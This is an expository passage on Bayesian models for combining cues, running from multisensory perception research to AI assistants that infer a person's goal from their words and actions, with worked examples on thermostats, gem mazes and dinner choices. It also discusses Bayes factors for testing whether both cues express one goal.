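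Another group of models gives each cue its own hidden value but assumes that the two values are usually close. An interaction prior expresses this assumption by assigning a probability to every pair of values. It has no term for sources or causes.

Bresciani, Dammeier and Ernst, in *Vision and touch are automatically integrated for the perception of sequences*, used the simplest form. For the thermostat, write s_w for the temperature behind the words and s_a for the temperature behind the actions:

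p(s_w, s_a) ∝ exp(−(s_w − s_a)² / (2τ²))

A plot of this prior over all pairs of temperatures has a ridge along the line where the two are equal. The ridge's width, τ, sets how strongly the two temperatures are linked. A width of zero gives forced fusion, and an infinite width gives segregation.

In their experiment, ten people watched two to four flashes while a device tapped a finger on their right hand, and counted either the flashes or the taps. The two numbers sometimes differed by one. Although people knew to ignore the other sense, an extra tap raised the number of flashes they reported by about 0.29, and an extra flash raised the number of taps by about 0.11. Under forced fusion, the two counts would have been equal, so these shifts would have added up to 1. They added up to 0.4, which Bresciani and colleagues explain with a ridge of intermediate width.

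Reliability still determined which sense had more influence. Touch was more reliable, and the model predicts that it should influence vision about twice as strongly as vision influences touch. The measured ratio was 2.7. The model predicted variability less accurately. When flashes and taps were presented together, variability should have fallen by 15% for flashes and 7% for taps, but it fell by 6% and 20%. Bresciani and colleagues consider this discrepancy within the margin of error, but the model predicted the larger reduction for flashes, and it occurred for taps.

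The ridge alone can't explain why a cue loses influence as the conflict grows. Because the ridge is Gaussian, each value pulls the other by a fixed proportion of the gap between them, as in forced fusion but more weakly. Bresciani and colleagues did not encounter this problem because their cues never differed by more than one event.

Roach, Heron and McGraw (2006), in *Resolving multisensory conflict*, added a constant, ω:

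p(s_w, s_a) ∝ ω + exp(−(s_w − s_a)² / (2τ²))

The constant keeps very different pairs possible. The next table shows how far the words pull the estimate of the temperature behind the actions, with a τ of 2 degrees, an ω of 0.05 and the usual normal errors (SDs of 1 and 2 degrees).

| Gap between the cues | Ridge only | Ridge plus constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.9 degrees | 0.8 degrees |
| 4 degrees | 1.8 degrees | 1.5 degrees |
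| 8 degrees | 3.6 degrees | 1.0 degrees |
| 12 degrees | 5.3 degrees | 0.02 degrees |

Roach and colleagues tested this on three people, including two of themselves. A light flickered and a noise pulsed at different rates, and participants judged the rate of one while ignoring the other. The researchers first adjusted the noise so that sight and hearing were equally precise, in which case forced fusion predicts a perceived rate halfway between the two rates. The shifts were smaller than that, and they almost disappeared when the ignored cue ran at 5 or 15 cycles per second against a reference of 10.

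After fitting τ and ω to each person, Roach and colleagues made hearing twice as precise as sight, and then half as precise. Without refitting, the model correctly predicted which sense would shift more and came close to the average results. They also found that the estimate has to be the mean of the posterior, because the most probable pair of rates would jump from partial integration to none, whereas people changed gradually.

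The two-source model implies a prior with nearly the same shape. The possibility of a common source puts some of the probability exactly on the line of equal values, forming a ridge with no width, and the possibility of separate sources spreads the rest over a broad hill. Körding and colleagues argue that this resemblance explains why interaction priors fitted people's responses so well. In their own data on patches and noises, both interaction priors, the ridge alone and the ridge plus a constant, fitted worse than the two-source model. Adding the constant improved the fit only a little, probably because the patch and the noise were never more than 20 degrees apart, which is only about twice the SD of the discrepancies that errors alone would produce.

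A ridge with some width may still suit words and actions better in one respect, because it allows two wishes to be related without being identical, as when someone generally likes 20 degrees but wants 21 this evening. The two-source model, as Körding and colleagues wrote it, treats two wishes as either equal or unrelated.

### A large error or another wish

These models can give similar estimates but imply different meanings for the setting of 25. The next table compares them in the 17/25 case, using the versions with a heavy tail on the dial and a constant in the interaction prior.

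| Model | Why the setting has little effect on the words | What the setting indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed errors | Very large errors sometimes happen | Very little |
| Unknown reliability | The person was probably careless | How careless the person was |
| Failed assumption | The usual link to the preference did not hold | Which rule the person followed instead |
| Interaction prior with a constant | The two temperatures are probably unrelated | A second temperature of about 24.0 °C |
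| Two sources | The setting probably has its own source | A second temperature of about 23.6 °C |

An assistant that estimates only the temperature behind the words can't distinguish the two-source model from some of these other models. For this estimate, the two-source model is a model of errors in the dial. With probability p_common, the setting falls near the preference behind the words, and otherwise it can fall anywhere that unrelated settings fall. The probability of a given setting therefore never drops below a certain floor, however far the preference is from it. Evidence that people discount a distant cue when judging another one is thus not enough to show that they infer a second source. Researchers also need to ask about the discounted cue, as Körding and colleagues did when they collected two answers on every trial.

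Heavy tails keep one strange setting from shifting the estimate much, but the compromise returns when the strange settings agree with each other. Suppose the person says "17" once and then sets the dial to 25 on ten evenings. If the assistant assumes one preference and an independent t error for each setting, ten large errors of exactly the same size are improbable. The most probable temperature therefore rises to 22.5 degrees, which is 5.5 degrees above the stated temperature and 2.5 below every setting. A model in which all ten settings share a second source can instead estimate two temperatures, one near 17 and the other near 25.

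Ten settings scattered between 10 and 30 degrees would instead suggest carelessness, because a second stable wish would explain them poorly. A single pair of cues can't show whether the settings cluster or scatter, so on the first evening the assistant's choice between a large error and another wish depends almost entirely on what it already believes about people and thermostats.

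## Multiplying the evidence from words and actions

An assistant can estimate the temperature a person wants as a value between the one they name and the one they set on the thermostat. Many other goals, such as getting the blue gem in a maze or having soup for dinner, are items on a list, with no values in between. To infer such a goal from words and actions, researchers usually assume that one goal produced both. For each goal on the list, they work out how probable the words and the actions would each be, then multiply the two probabilities.

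### From a goal to a request and a series of moves

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) built a model of this kind for a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A human and a robot move through a maze to get one of four coloured gems for the human. Locked doors block some routes, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The human can ask the robot for help, and an observer tries to work out which gem the team wants.

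The model describes how a goal leads to words and actions in four steps.

1. Choose a goal. Each gem has a prior probability of 1/4.
2. Plan. A planning program finds the cheapest way for the human and the robot to get the gem together, and works out how much worse each alternative move would be.
3. Speak. The model picks out the important actions in the cheapest plan, such as handing over a key, and a language model (a version of GPT-3) turns them into a request.
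4. Act. The human and the robot usually choose moves that fit the plan, but sometimes choose worse ones.

The fourth step needs a rule for how often people choose worse moves. The usual one is

P(move | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the move) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible moves

The cost of a move covers the whole remaining journey if it starts with that move. The rationality parameter, β, measures how closely the person's choices follow their goal. Suppose the blue gem is 10 steps away if the person goes left and 12 if they go right. With a β of 0, someone who wants the blue gem goes left half the time. With a β of 0.5 they go left 73% of the time, and with a β of 1, 88% of the time.

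The observer runs the steps in reverse. For each gem, it asks how probable the request would be, given the help that the plan for that gem requires. The language model supplies only this probability and never chooses a gem itself. The observer then asks how probable each move would be, and multiplies everything together:

P(g | u, a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(u | g) × P(a₁ | g) × … × P(a_T | g)

Here g is the goal, u is the utterance and a₁ to a_T are the moves. The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the goal and its plan are known, the words don't help predict the moves.

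In one maze, the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" They could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to the red door, so the request makes the yellow and blue gems more likely goals. The human's later moves help distinguish between those two.

### How well the model works

Ying and colleagues showed 20 animated puzzles to 120 people, half of whom also read the human's instructions. Each animation paused four or five times so that participants could choose the gem or gems they thought most likely. The model's probabilities correlated with the average judgments at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. A version of the model without the instructions correlated at only 0.87 with the judgments of people who had read them.

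The words mattered most at the start. Before any moves, people who had read the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for those who had not. By the end, the figures were 0.94 and 0.92.

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) turned the observer into an assistant, CLIPS, which infers the human's goal and then helps. They tested it on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household tasks, such as setting a table. The table below shows the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

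| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A perfect score was impossible because several goals remained possible in some puzzles. The 100 people who judged the gem puzzles gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's inferences about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with their judgments, and its choices of help had a correlation of 0.96. In the gem puzzles, plans took 1.26 times as long when the assistant used only words and 1.68 times as long when it used only actions.

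### Few tests put words and actions in conflict

Neither study tested cases where words and actions conflicted. Ying and colleagues wrote each instruction to fit a particular series of moves. Some instructions in the CLIPS problems were vague or incomplete, such as a request for one red key when the plan needs two, but none pointed to a different goal from the moves.

In one puzzle, the human asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one. These cues can fit a single plan even though they seem to conflict, because the human can fetch the red key while the robot fetches the yellow one. CLIPS inferred that the goal was one of three gems that fitted both cues. The results therefore show that multiplication works well when words and actions complement each other, which is an easier problem than choosing between them when they disagree.

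Most later tests have the same gap. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested a cooking robot called BALI in 967 simulated trials. Each simulated person stated two food preferences and cooked a recipe that satisfied both, without mistakes or changes of mind. BALI's best guess was right 57.5% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% of a method that used only dialogue, but BALI made less than half as many unhelpful moves. Its accuracy rose above 75% only when it could ask questions.

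Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, used 400 household episodes in which a person acts and then gives a robot an unclear instruction. The episodes have four levels of ambiguity, none of which is a conflict between the action and the instruction. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) uses the gem maze again, with instructions that may be incomplete, irrelevant or invalid. An irrelevant instruction gives little information about the goal, rather than pointing to the wrong goal as a conflicting instruction does.

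An important exception is *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a set of questions about pairs of people who may help each other, hinder each other or act independently, and some of whom lie. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. Jessica was probably trying to help if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table.

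Multiplying the evidence can still work when a speaker lies, if the model includes the speaker's beliefs and makes false directions probable for someone who wants to hinder the listener. A single goal then explains both the helpful-sounding words and the unhelpful result. The method introduced with MuMA-ToM works this way and answered 76.6% of the questions correctly. Liao and colleagues reached 92.6% by also controlling which evidence counts towards which conclusion. For example, an event that a person never saw can't count as evidence of what they believed.

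CLIPS has no such explanation because it assumes that the speaker is cooperating. Even the questions in *MuMA-ToM* cover only one social goal at a time, and none concerns a person whose words express one wish while their actions serve another.

Newer systems still multiply the evidence from words and actions, but language models supply more of the inputs. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes the possible goals and beliefs and estimates every probability linking them to words and actions. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the language model predicts what a person would do under each possible goal, and the robot compares these predictions with the person's actual moves and messages.

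In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) start from the same product of likelihoods. But they ask the language model to rate how well each possible intention fits the conversation, because the probabilities the model assigns to exact wordings often change with typos and text length.

Words can also change what actions mean. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave their model and human participants different written rules for the same mazes, for example, that a door needs two keys instead of one. A person who passes the first door with one key in hand may be following an efficient plan under one rule but wasting steps under the other. Words of this kind belong inside the planner, because multiplying them in as a separate cue would miss their effect on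 what the actions mean.

### Forced fusion over a list of goals

Every factor in the product refers to the same goal, so the method is forced fusion. With normally distributed errors, it produces a reliability-weighted average. When the choice is among a list of goals, it favors the goal or goals most compatible with both cues taken together.

The rationality parameter, β, plays much the same role for moves as reliability does for the thermostat. Suppose a person can step left or right. Stepping left has the lower cost if they want the blue gem, and stepping right has the lower cost, by the same amount, if they want the red one. A step to the left then favours the blue gem by odds of exp(β × cost difference). Doubling β squares these odds, for instance from 2:1 to 4:1. Doubling a cue's reliability has the same effect on the odds between two temperatures.

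The parallel has limits, because the odds may not be exactly squared if there are more than two moves or if the effort they take differs less neatly. Also, a move that is equally good for two goals can't distinguish them, however rational the person is.

Experimenters can measure β by testing each kind of evidence separately, much as they measure the precision of sight or touch. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this for demonstrations, choices between two options, and decisions about when to stop a robot. They collected feedback for known goals, found the β that best fit it, and used that value to infer unknown goals. This worked better than giving every kind of feedback the same default value.

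They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The probability of a mistake under the person's true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so an assistant that expects near-perfect choices will abandon the right goal after a few bad ones. If the assumed β is too low, the assistant learns more slowly but is less likely to become sure of the wrong goal.

Neither words nor actions deserve more weight in every case. In the CLIPS tests, words alone identified the goal better than actions alone. But *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more accurately through choices than through written instructions, apparently because they struggled to put the preferences into words.

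### A goal that neither cue favours

Suppose a person says they want "something light" for dinner, then takes out coconut milk and curry paste. Before these cues, the assistant considered three dishes equally likely, a salad, a curry and a spicy coconut soup. The first two rows of the next table use invented numbers to show how strongly each cue supports each dish on its own.

| | Salad | Curry | Soup |
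|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Actions | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Product | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.0196 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The soup ends up the most probable dish, although each cue on its own lowers its probability from 0.33 to 0.14. The soup leads because the words almost rule out the curry and the actions almost rule out the salad.

This is a sensible compromise if the person is making one dish and the numbers reflect real facts about food. Few people would put coconut milk and curry paste in a salad, and few would call a rich curry light. A coconut soup fits both cues reasonably well, so it is favored over dishes that fit one cue better but hardly fit the other.

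The result is much less trustworthy if it depends on badly estimated small probabilities. The soup is the most probable choice only because the two lowest values are 0.01. If they were 0.05 and the highest values were reduced to 0.81, the salad and the curry would each have a probability of 0.40 and the soup 0.19. Few assistants can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, especially when a language model supplies the estimate.

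Models of speech and action are also least reliable when they assign small probabilities. Ying and colleagues assume that a request always describes part of the most efficient plan, and acknowledge that real speakers may leave something out or have a less efficient plan in mind. Speech recognition adds further errors. *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can't tell whether someone said "tomato" or "potato".

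The assistant can allow for such failures. Suppose it gives each cue a 10% chance of carrying no information about the dish, perhaps because it misheard the words or the person was only tidying the cupboard. The probabilities become 0.36 for the salad, 0.36 for the curry and 0.27 for the soup. Like the heavy tails in the thermostat example, this allowance stops either cue from almost ruling out a goal.

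The third goal can also win because of how the assistant drew up its list. Suppose the third option were "something else" instead of soup. The words might support it because of a sandwich, and the actions because of a stir-fry. Multiplying 0.14 by 0.14 would treat these as the same dish. If the assistant listed them separately, with support of 0.13 and 0.01 from the words and 0.01 and 0.13 from the actions, the two together would have a probability of only 0.13, down from 0.54. (This assumes that all four dishes were equally likely beforehand.)

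The compromise is wrong for a different reason if the person has two goals. They may want a salad tonight and be taking out the ingredients for tomorrow's curry. Better estimates for the three dishes wouldn't help, because the model can't represent two goals. The products in the table add up to only 0.037, compared with 0.74 if the actions had supported the dishes exactly as the words did. A test of whether both cues express one goal would use this low total, but rescaling the products removes it.

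Adding the evidence instead of multiplying it would avoid the surprise winner. Averaging the first two rows gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. BALI adds in a similar way when it chooses an action, scoring each option by a weighted sum of how well it serves the likely goals and the stated preferences. But adding would also miss the soup when it is the right answer, because a goal that fits both cues moderately well can't beat one that fits a single cue very well.

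The answer also depends on how rational the assistant assumes the person is. The next table shows the probabilities when the assistant halves or doubles β for the actions and treats the words as before.

| Rationality parameter for actions | Salad | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Original | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Double | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

The table assumes that doubling β squares the odds between any two dishes. Each dish ranks first once, even though the words and actions stay the same. An assistant that knows β only to within a factor of two should therefore not treat any of the three answers as settled.

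### When many actions outweigh one statement

A person usually speaks once and then acts many times, and each action enters the product as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose someone says they want the blue gem, and the assistant judges that statement 20 times as probable if they want the blue gem as if they want the red one. They then take five steps, each twice as probable if they want the red gem. The steps favour the red gem by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, which outweighs the statement. If the two gems were equally likely beforehand, the red one now has a probability of 0.62. After ten such steps, the probability would be 0.98.

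Multiplying the evidence is correct if the steps are independent given the goal. Five weak but separate reasons to doubt a statement can add up to a strong one, just as ten readings from an imprecise thermometer can be more informative than one reading from a precise one.

But the five steps may all depend on one assumption. Suppose the assistant thinks the person knows about a shortcut to the blue gem. If they don't, they will take the same corridor for either gem, and the assistant will repeat the same mistake five times by counting each step as separate evidence for the red one.

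Even a small chance of such a mistake matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person doesn't know the shortcut and would certainly take this corridor for either gem. The probability of the five steps is

- 0.9 × (2/3)⁵ + 0.1 = 0.219 if they want the red gem
- 0.9 × (1/3)⁵ + 0.1 = 0.104 if they want the blue gem

The steps now favour the red gem by only 2.1 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. The statement easily outweighs them, so the blue gem has a probability of 0.90.

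The evidence is weak because the same mistake would affect all five steps. If each step had a separate 10% chance of being uninformative in this way, the five together would still favour the red gem by about 16 to 1. With a shared mistake, the first step favours it by 1.75 to 1 and the other four add almost nothing. Observing more steps in the same corridor can't make up for not knowing whether the person has seen the shortcut.

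Both gem studies had problems of this kind. Ying and colleagues noticed that their model could make errors when the human stood still for a few extra steps. The model is built on the assumption that people move efficiently towards their goal, so it treats each pause as evidence for some goals over others, even if the person is only thinking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar error in assistants that treat their own behaviour as evidence. An assistant that hasn't moved yet may reason that it would have moved if the team had needed its help, and conclude that the human wants something they can get alone. Each further step it waits seems to confirm this. CLIPS avoids the problem by leaving the assistant's own moves out of the product.

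CLIPS also allows for people who prefer to do less of the work. In the gem puzzles, it considers four possible sets of costs for the human's and the robot's actions, so it does not infer that a person who leaves a nearby key for the robot wants a different gem. This protects CLIPS against one shared mistake, which the researchers had to anticipate.

Uncertainty about β offers some more general protection. CLIPS starts with a range of possible values and updates them as the person moves. Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to be walking at random or to choose the better step five times out of six. A single step still favours the red gem by 2 to 1, but five steps favour it by only 14 to 1, because a person who wanted the blue gem could have taken them by walking at random. The statement favours the blue gem by 20 to 1, so the combined evidence slightly favours blue.

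This only delays the problem. Ten steps in the same direction don't look random, so they would favour the red gem by about 166 to 1. But someone who doesn't know a shortcut walks just as purposefully as someone who wants the red gem, so the assistant needs to consider what the person knows as well as how carefully they choose.

AutoToM can add a person's beliefs to its model when they would help, but whether it does depends mainly on how uncertain its answer is. Repeated actions can hide the need for beliefs by reducing that uncertainty. After ten steps that each favor the red gem 2 to 1, the model without beliefs already gives a 98% probability that the person wants the red gem, even though they said they wanted the blue one.

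## Testing whether words and actions express the same goal

An assistant that multiplies the evidence from words and actions assumes that both express one goal. The two-source model from perception is one way to test this assumption. No published study appears to have fitted that model to people whose words and actions point to different goals, so applying it to goals is an extrapolation. The mathematics transfers easily, but a second source means something different for goals than it does in perception.

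### The Bayes factor for a shared goal

Suppose either one goal lies behind both the words and the actions, or each has its own goal, drawn independently from the prior. If there is one goal, the probability of the two cues together is

P(w, a | one goal) = Σ P(g) × P(w | g) × P(a | g)

Here w is the words, a is the actions, and Σ means adding up over every goal g on the list. By Bayes' rule, P(w | g) equals P(g | w) × P(w) / P(g), and the same holds for the actions. Substituting both gives

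P(w, a | one goal) = P(w) × P(a) × Σ P(g | w) × P(g | a) / P(g)

If there are two unrelated goals, the words and the actions are independent, and their joint probability is just P(w) × P(a). Dividing the first result by the second leaves

Bayes factor = Σ P(g | w) × P(g | a) / P(g)

The formula for faces and situations that Goel and colleagues tested uses the same terms as this sum but rescales them to total one. The Bayes factor is their total before rescaling. For the person who smiles after losing their wallet, the Bayes factor is 0.52, which means the smile is about half as probable if it is a reaction to the loss as it would be if it were unrelated.

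In the dinner example, a person asks for "something light" and takes out coconut milk and curry paste. For each dish (salad, curry and soup), we multiply its probability given the words by its probability given the action. These products add up to 0.0366. Each dish has a prior of 1/3, so the Bayes factor for one shared goal is three times this sum, or 0.11. The cues are therefore about nine times as probable if they come from two unrelated goals. With a common-source prior of 0.8, the odds of one goal fall from 4:1 to 0.44:1, a probability of 0.31.

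The assistant can then use model averaging, as it did for temperatures.

| | Salad | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming one goal | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Goal behind the words, averaged | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Goal behind the actions, averaged | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The soup ranked first when the assistant assumed one goal, but it is now second in both rows. Averaging here mixes the probabilities of dishes already on the list, so it can't produce a meaningless dish halfway between two others.

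### What the Bayes factor measures

If one cue carries no information about the goal, the Bayes factor is exactly 1 and the assistant keeps its prior. Agreement between the cues raises the factor, but only slightly when the list of possible dishes is short. If the person had taken out lettuce, and this supported each of the three dishes as strongly as the words did, the factor would be 2.2 and the probability of one goal would rise from 0.8 to 0.90. Even if both cues left no doubt about the dish, the factor could only reach 3. Agreement on a dish that one person in a hundred wants could raise it to 100, because two unrelated goals would rarely both be that dish.

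Some robots treat a conflict between cues only as uncertainty. In *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Trick, Koert and colleagues (2019) built a robot that helps prepare food. It makes separate estimates of what a person wants based on speech, gestures, gaze and the objects in the scene, then multiplies the four estimates. When the cues conflict, the combined estimate is less certain, which Trick and colleagues consider desirable.

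However, vague cues that agree can also produce an uncertain product. Suppose words and actions both lean weakly toward the soup, each giving probabilities of about 0.28 for the salad, 0.28 for the curry and 0.43 for the soup. Multiplying them and normalizing gives 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54, the same as in the conflict over dinner. But the Bayes factor is 1.04 for the vague cues and 0.11 for the conflicting ones.

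Measuring how much two cues differ doesn't show whether one goal produced both, either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes people as holding several layers of preference, and suggests measuring disagreement between layers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how differently two layers would guide behaviour, from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 (in bits) for sets with no overlap. It is 0.78 for the conflict over dinner. If the actions carried no information, it would still be 0.25, even though the assistant would then have no reason to suspect a second goal.

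The Bayes factor is also sensitive to errors in the probabilities used to calculate it. If the two lowest probabilities in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the highest were 0.81, the factor would be 0.30, and the probability of one goal would rise from 0.31 to 0.55. An assistant that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance therefore can't tell whether one goal or two is more likely here.

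The result also depends on what "unrelated" means. Someone planning tonight's dinner and tomorrow's will probably avoid repeating a dish. If the second dish is always different from the first, a conflict becomes more probable under two goals, and the probability of one goal falls from 0.31 to 0.23.

### Choosing the common-source prior

The same conflict over dinner leads to very different conclusions depending on what the assistant believed beforehand.

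| Common-source prior | Probability of one goal after the conflict |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

Astronomers matching star catalogues can calculate the prior probability of a match from the density of detections. *SkyQuery* (2012), which describes software for this task, notes that this density and the Bayes factor together give a probability for each match. An assistant can't calculate a prior for whether words and actions express the same goal in this way, because it has no catalogue of the person's wishes to count.

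The prior probability that words and actions express the same goal can still depend on the circumstances. As with the thermostat, a short delay between them justifies a higher prior. So does a shared topic, because a remark about lunch is weak evidence about what someone wants for dinner.

The assistant should also ask whether the words are about this choice. One curry is compatible with "I'm trying to eat lighter these days", which describes a general aim, but the curry paste conflicts more directly with "Something light tonight", which is about this meal. A request made to the assistant may also warrant a slightly higher prior that words and actions express the same goal than an overheard remark would, though the evidence for this comes only from people's judgements of where a voice is coming from.

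A person's track record is a better guide. *A phonologically congruent sound boosts a visual target into perceptual awareness* explains that after a series of matching sights and sounds, people expect the next pair to share a source, and that mismatches lower this expectation. An assistant could similarly count how often a person's actions match their words. Suppose it treats its prior of 0.8 as four matches and one mismatch. After ten more occasions on which the person clearly did as they said, the prior would be 14/15, or 0.93, and the probability that their words and actions express the same goal in the conflict over dinner would be 0.61. If they had followed through on only five of the ten, the prior would be 0.6 and the resulting probability 0.14.

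Agreement over a short list is such weak evidence of a shared goal that most of the evidence has to come from context. *Clustering belief functions based on attracting and conflicting metalevel evidence* describes a method for sorting a mixed set of reports into groups that concern the same event. The method similarly takes the evidence for grouping reports from an outside source, and uses conflicts between the reports to calculate the evidence for separating them.

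The assistant must set the prior without using the discrepancy. If it lowers p_common because the coconut milk looks odd and then applies the Bayes factor, it counts the same conflict twice.

### What a second source can be in a person

A sight and a sound with separate sources usually come from two objects. When a person's words and actions have separate sources, the second source can be a false belief, a slip, a changed goal, poor self-knowledge, weak will or a wish to please an audience.

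Several of these involve only one goal. Someone who thinks coconut milk is low in fat may want a light dinner and be wrong about how to make one. Someone who reached for the wrong jar doesn't want curry. A person who changed their mind had one goal when they spoke and has another now, and the assistant should usually help with the current one.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a harder example. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always chooses cake. Two explanations fit both her words and her past choices. She may have asked for toast only to impress her friends, without ever wanting to eat it. Or she may want to start eating healthily and give in to cake in moments of weakness, in which case toast may be what she wants most.

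Neither words nor actions directly show what someone wants. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises a distinction from economics and marketing between stated preferences, which tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, and choices, which also reflect context and trade-offs. A low probability of a shared source therefore means that the assumed link between one goal and both cues has probably failed somewhere, but it doesn't establish that the person wants two things.

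### Why one conflict is not enough

Suppose the person has two unrelated goals, making a salad and tidying the cupboard, and takes out the curry paste only to tidy. If people who are tidying take out curry paste as often as people in general do, the probability of the two cues is again P(w) × P(a), so the conflict isn't evidence for either explanation over the other.

For example, the assistant might start with a probability of 0.8 for one goal behind both cues, 0.1 for tidying and 0.1 for two goals. After it observes the conflict, these become 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35. The conflict raises both alternatives equally, so one could become more probable than the other only if their priors differed.

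Further actions can better distinguish a second goal from tidying. Suppose the person takes out another ingredient that supports the three dishes exactly as the first ones did. Two actions toward making one curry are 2.2 times as likely to match as two unrelated acts of tidying, so the probability of a second goal rises to 0.56 and that of tidying falls to 0.25. After a third such ingredient, they are 0.70 and 0.13. But this assumes that tidying turns up unrelated items. Someone clearing a shelf where all the curry ingredients are kept together would take out the same items, so the assistant learns more if it sees whether the person starts to cook.

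Different explanations call for different observations.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| False belief | The person changes course on learning the fact |
| Slip | They put the jar back or correct themselves |
| Changed goal | What they say next matches what they are doing |
| Poor self-knowledge | They keep making the same choice and are content with it afterwards |
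| Weak will | They choose differently when they decide in advance |
| Audience to please | They say something else when the audience has gone |

None of these tests is conclusive. A person who decides in advance may also choose differently because they can't foresee how hungry they will be. Asking the person is another option, but their answer is another statement, open to most of the same doubts.

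Feedback can reveal an unreliable cue. In *Learning Multimodal Confidence for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a robot separate weights for speech, gestures and gaze. The robot raises each cue's probabilities to the power of that cue's weight before multiplying them together, so a cue with a weight near zero has almost no effect. In kitchen tasks, the robot learned suitable weights from about 32 to 64 interactions in which its human partner also supplied the right answer. But each answer named only one correct intention, so if a person's gaze regularly followed a second interest, such as a snack for later, this method would treat gaze as unreliable.

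Economists can compare many choices to test whether survey answers and real purchases reflect the same preferences. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, examine a widely used test of this kind. Researchers fit one model in which preferences are the same in both settings and another in which they can differ, then check whether the second explains the data significantly better. Both models let the amount of random variation differ between settings, so noisier survey answers don't by themselves count as different preferences. If only some preferences differ, such as those about price, researchers can estimate those separately and keep the rest in common, and a person's words and actions could likewise partly share a goal.

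Helveston and colleagues found in simulations that this test can fail in both directions. It missed a real difference between survey answers and purchases when a product feature missing from the model happened to distort the estimates from purchases by the same amount. It could also wrongly reject shared preferences when all the purchases came from a few fixed sets of products, as is typical for cars. The test compares groups of buyers rather than one person's words and actions, but the second failure suggests that an assistant should watch someone choose among varied options, rather than make the same choice many times, before concluding that they have two goals.

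With more cues, the assistant also has to work out which belong together. *Probabilistic Cross-Identification of Astronomical Sources* extends the Bayes factor to any number of observations, but this factor compares the hypothesis of a single object with the alternatives and doesn't list every grouping. Three cues can be grouped in five ways, and five cues in 52. Schubert, in *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, addresses this problem for reports that don't specify which event they refer to. The method calculates how plausible it is that each report belongs to each group, and is meant to estimate the number of groups. An assistant could use a similar method to decide that "something light" and the lettuce concern tonight, and that the curry paste and the rice concern tomorrow.

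### Where the analogy with perception weakens

The two-source model applies to categories as well as positions on a scale. When people hear a voice say "ba" and see a face mouth "ga", they often perceive "da", a syllable that neither cue favours. This is the McGurk illusion, and it resembles the example in which the soup unexpectedly won. *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion* reports an experiment in which observers identified syllables and judged whether the voice and the face had a common cause. When the voice and face matched, correct judgements of a common cause tended to go with correct identification of the syllable. People can evidently make both kinds of judgement about categories.

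The larger difficulty is deciding what to do with two answers. In the experiment by Körding and colleagues, participants reported both where they saw the patch and where they heard the noise, so they did not have to choose between the two positions.

If an assistant concludes that the words express a wish for salad and the actions a wish for curry, it may be able to help with only one of them. In the example, each dish has a probability of 0.66 of being the goal behind its own cue. The model doesn't rank either goal above the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about what the assistant is for. *Constructive Alignment* warns that systems which collapse several layers of preference into one objective favour whichever signals are easiest to observe or optimise. For example, a shopping site may serve its customers' clicks only because clicks are easier to observe or optimise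 than other signals of what customers want.

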